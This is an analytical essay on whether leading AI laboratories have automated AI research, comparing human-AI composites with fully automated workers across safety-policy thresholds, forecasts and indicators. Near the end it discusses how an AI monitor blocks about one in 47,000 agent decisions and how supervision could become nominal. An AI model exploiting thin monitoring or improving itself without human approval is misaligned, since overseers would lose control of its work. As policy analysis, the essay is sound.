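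The heaviest tenth of agent users among OpenAI's researchers spend over ten times the median. Some of them may have found ways to keep dozens of agents busy on good ideas, while others may be paying for a lot of failed attempts, which cost as much to run as successful ones. We can't tell which from the spending or from the ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to every human workday, because both measure only what goes into the research. OpenAI would need something like METR's comparison of progress before and after to show how much faster its research has become.

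### Composites, with some supervised workers inside

Both companies are composites. People and AI do the research together, and neither could keep up the present pace alone. People choose the directions, decide which results to believe and approve what goes into the next large model. Even if Claude could lead a good part of the tasks, it would fail the replacement test for an automated worker, because colleagues would have to set its assignments and check its work.

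Current AI agents rely on a few general models, unlike the composites that Drexler imagined in 2019. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes its current agents as able to run code and hand hours of work to other agents. On such tasks, Claude already works with an employee much as a junior researcher works with a supervisor. Anthropic places "closing the loop", where Claude could continuously improve Claude, in the future but gives no date.

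METR's estimate is thus evidence about the second route to automation. A composite of people and AI seems to have roughly doubled the pace of a leading laboratory on tasks that are easy to score, with people still making the important decisions. That is more than Greenblatt expected. The speedup also means that people must spend far less time on each project than they used to. By Amdahl's law, a researcher uplift of 3.7 is possible only if a project that once took a person 100 hours now takes no more than 27 hours of that person's time. At an uplift of 2.4, the limit is 42 hours.

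The doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Steady progress at 1.9 times the old rate and progress that is still speeding up would both fit the test scores fairly well, because a year of scores from a handful of models is too little to tell them apart. METR sees a substantial risk that better models will accelerate the work further, particularly since it found no bottleneck that would prevent this.

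Outsiders may also find it hard to tell when a composite has become something else. Anthropic's models could take over the main stages of training while staff kept reading reports and approving requests, and the models would still count as supervised in measurements of the share of work that Claude "leads". One revealing test would be to measure what happens when most of the researchers take the same week off. If the experiments stopped within days because nobody was there to decide what to try next, the company would still have a composite. If the work continued, and the choices made that week were as good as those people usually make, it would have automated workers.

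## How forecasts and safety thresholds define automation

AI companies publish safety policies that commit them to extra precautions once AI reaches a certain level, and forecasters publish the dates when they expect AI to reach that level. Both must define what counts as automated AI research. They can do this by naming the worker AI would have to replace or a pace of progress.

A company can reach a milestone defined by pace without reaching one defined by replacement, and the reverse is also possible. In the first case, a composite might double the company's pace even though no AI system could take over anybody's job there. In the second, a company might replace all its researchers with AI systems that work at the same speed and cost. Its research would then be completely automated, but its models would improve only as fast as before. The company would probably run more copies soon, but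 by Greenblatt's formula its research staff would have to work the equivalent of 3.5 times as fast to double the pace on the same chips.

### What the companies' policies count

In its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI warned of an AI that keeps improving itself, causing a burst of progress that "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer). The April 2025 version had two levels for self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached the "Critical" level if it worked as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept that up for several months. A composite that doubled OpenAI's pace would almost certainly count as High, because doubling the pace takes more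 help than one assistant per researcher, but it would fall far short of Critical.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 had separate levels for accelerating AI research and for automating it. AI would reach the first level by substantially accelerating progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It would reach the second if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. The composite of AI services would reach only the first level.

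Anthropic has reworded its thresholds several times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had one level for AI that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for a doubling of the pace of progress. In February 2026 the company described the higher level as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean either that capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic then clarified that it meant capabilities.

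The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can now reach its threshold for automated R&D in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is a much harder test than replacing one junior researcher. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress, so that two years' worth happens in one.

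To judge the doubling, Anthropic compares its pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues. None of these conditions requires AI to replace anyone, so a composite can meet the threshold.

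### Why doubling progress takes so much more than doubling productivity

The clarification about researchers' productivity moved the threshold a long way. The reasoning comes from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Progress comes partly from better software and partly from larger training runs. Let *f* be the share that normally comes from software, and suppose the training runs keep growing at the old rate. To double the overall pace, software has to improve faster by a factor of

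(1 + *f*) ÷ *f*.

This is 2.5 if software normally provides two thirds of the progress and 3 if it provides half, which matches Cotra's range. She widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress 2–3 times faster requires a researcher uplift of 4–9. Greenblatt's formula gives labour slightly more weight and would put the required uplift at about 3.5–7. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need an uplift of about 10. She notes that this is close to the 12 they reported in the Slack polls, though METR considers those polls very weak evidence.

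By the same reasoning, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up software progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. If software normally provides half of all progress, the overall pace rises by 20%. On Kwa's estimate of 2.5, Anthropic's staff had already more than doubled their productivity by spring 2026. Under the other reading of the policy, the company would therefore have crossed its threshold months before the argument about it began.

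### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could contribute to the same danger by substantially speeding up AI research before fully automating it. In other words, Anthropic had looked for an automated worker and hadn't considered a suite of AI services. It had also mistakenly counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one.

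METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence is decent evidence against an automated worker, but weak evidence against a composite that was speeding up work inside the company.

In August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had begun for reasons other than AI, but considered its models a key factor in the faster trends continuing. Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5, which leaves open whether the figure is above or below the threshold of 2.

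In its 5 November review of the August report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

A day later, Cotra concluded from METR's separate assessment of Anthropic that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in that assessment and hadn't read the unredacted version. She reasoned that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

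The argument depends on which earlier period counts as "before." METR's estimate of 1.9 compares the latest year with Anthropic's pace up to October 2025, but the policy also requires a comparison with the company's fastest extended period of progress without much help from AI. METR suspects that progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% higher than the average METR used, the estimate falls to about 1.6.

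The comparison with a company that had no significant help from AI is harder still. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the other 20% would have happened anyway and belongs in the baseline. Let *x* be the current pace relative to the old one. AI has then doubled the pace only if

*x* ÷ [1 + 0.2 × (*x* − 1)] = 2,

which gives an *x* of about 2.7. METR's staff thought the true factor could be as high as 3, so this isn't out of the question, but their best guess is well below it. On the pace that METR observed, Cotra's conclusion is possible but far from certain. It is easier to defend on the pace that Anthropic could expect, because METR saw a substantial risk of further acceleration and found no bottleneck that would prevent it.

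Anthropic came round to the same conclusion within days, and expectation was its reason. The relevant statements are in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public:

- On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It hadn't designated any current model as exceeding it, as UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* also reports.
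- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

The day before that last filing, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated in the system card that the model didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Anthropic also wrote that the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

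This is awkward for a safety policy, because companies usually test one model at a time, just before releasing it. Testers can look for a model's ability to replace a researcher, but the pace of a composite also depends on the staff, the chips, the other models and how the company organises the work. No test of Mythos 5.2 alone could have shown that Anthropic had met its threshold.

Anthropic hasn't published which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and its forecasts were among the material it removed from METR's report. Relying on forecasts is still sensible, because a benchmark score can show faster research only after that research has produced a model, and a company that waited for the scores would take its precautions late. But outsiders can check scores more easily than forecasts.

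### What follows from crossing it

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of what it hopes to achieve, but doesn't oblige it to stop. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them unilaterally.

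According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If a new model advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. The rule applies whether a person or an AI system directs the research, so it restrains a composite as much as an automated worker. The blog objects that nobody outside the company can verify the original training date, and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety.

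In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. Twenty days earlier, his company had declared that its threshold for automated R&D had been met. A reader who saw only one of these statements could easily misjudge how far automation had gone.

Anthropic treats full automation as a separate problem. In the filing of 2 November, it said it did not currently expect to be able to safely use Claude to design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It was considering a policy change to keep people in control of that work.

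### Forecast dates and what would settle them

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, depicts a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. The group's later forecasts use an "automated coder", meaning AI that could do all of a leading project's coding without human programmers. A composite could meet either definition, since people could still choose the experiments. It wouldn't qualify if people also wrote some of the code, even if it doubled the pace.

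This makes it hard to say whether the forecast is early or late. Mowshowitz considers the doubled pace at Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Cotra thinks METR's findings point to much shorter timelines than the *AI 2027* team has projected, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Both compare the pace of progress, which doesn't establish that a company can do without its programmers. The scenario could therefore underestimate the pace and still predict the replacement of programmers too early.

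OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the goal doesn't specify how much it should speed up research. The Indian Express quotes the company's hope that it will "further progress on deep learning and alignment", which a good research assistant could do today. The word "researcher" suggests a system that could do a researcher's job, in which case OpenAI could triple its pace of research by March 2028 and still miss its goal.

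Some forecasters extrapolate the share of work that Claude leads. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. If it grows linearly from 1%, it will reach 92% in December 2027. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, with the odds multiplying by the same factor every six months, it will reach 92% in February 2027. A person would still supervise every task at that level, and two data points are too few to determine which curve is right.

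The 25 researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed in 2025 mostly agreed on the order of events but not on the timing. Seventeen described much the same path, ending with AI that runs complete research cycles by itself. One professor predicted that at that stage "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". A composite that doubled the pace of research would belong to one of the two earlier stages, because the stages don't depend on speed. It would still meet the interviewers' loose definition of automated AI research, which required only a meaningful contribution.

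Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They aren't a representative sample of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had published on the subject or because an earlier participant recommended them, and those who agreed to talk probably took it more seriously than those who didn't. Even within this group, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

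| Milestone | What it measures | Does a composite that doubles the pace count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High level (2025) | Help to researchers | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI's Critical level (2025) | Replacement, or five times the pace | No |
| Google DeepMind's two levels (2025) | Pace for one, replacement for the other | Only for the pace level |
| Anthropic's threshold (July 2026) | Replacement or pace | Yes, if AI causes enough of the doubling and more is likely to follow |
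| Superhuman coder in *AI 2027* (March 2027) | Replacement and speed, for coding only | Only if AI also does the coding to that standard |
| OpenAI's AI researcher (March 2028) | Apparently replacement | Probably not |
| Last stage in the 2025 interviews (no agreed date) | Replacement | No |

### Signs that would reveal each route

Some proposed indicators can detect only full automation. Two examples are Sarma and colleagues' search for a system that sets its own research agenda and the AI Security Institute's strict definition of recursive self-improvement. An automated worker with enough freedom would meet both tests, and so would a suite of services that ran without people. A composite would meet neither, however fast it worked, as long as a person still approved the next experiment.

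The length of the tasks AI can do also mainly measures progress toward an automated worker. A system that completes forty-hour projects alone is getting close to doing a researcher's job. But a company could speed up its research a great deal with services that each work for ten minutes.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of work and whom companies hire. Both measures are better suited to composites. Outsiders can also partly observe hiring through job advertisements and staff profiles, though companies hire or fire people for many reasons other than automation.

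Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers the range between the two. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the company's AI research in August 2026, but Claude hadn't reached AL5, the fully autonomous level, in any area. A rise in AL5 work would be a warning that automated workers were coming. The index is less useful for a composite, because better collaboration could double the pace of research without moving any task to a higher level.

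The same figures give a rough idea of how little human attention the agents' work gets. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of its research and engineering agents' decisions that month. Its automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another system flagged transcripts for review and passed about 50 urgent cases a week to people, or one for every four or five million decisions. These are security checks, so they don't show how often people steered the research itself, but a company could count that in the same way. If human decisions per experiment kept falling and progress didn't slow, the composite would be getting closer to running without its people.

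Measuring the pace of progress would detect either route only after the acceleration had begun, and wouldn't show which route was responsible. It also requires access to unreleased models. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on this, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four expected public release. Many pointed to competition or the shortage of chips. One reckoned that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, so selling it to customers would be a waste. Others said companies can't hold models back because they need revenue to satisfy their investors. If companies do keep these models to themselves, outsiders who test public products would be measuring systems well behind the ones doing the research.

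Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, but they were split on "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. The wording of a red line matters as much as that of a forecast. Field and colleagues cite an international statement from Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". An automated worker that trained its successor overnight without approval would cross that line, but a composite could double or triple the pace of AI progress and stay within it, as long as a person approved each new model.
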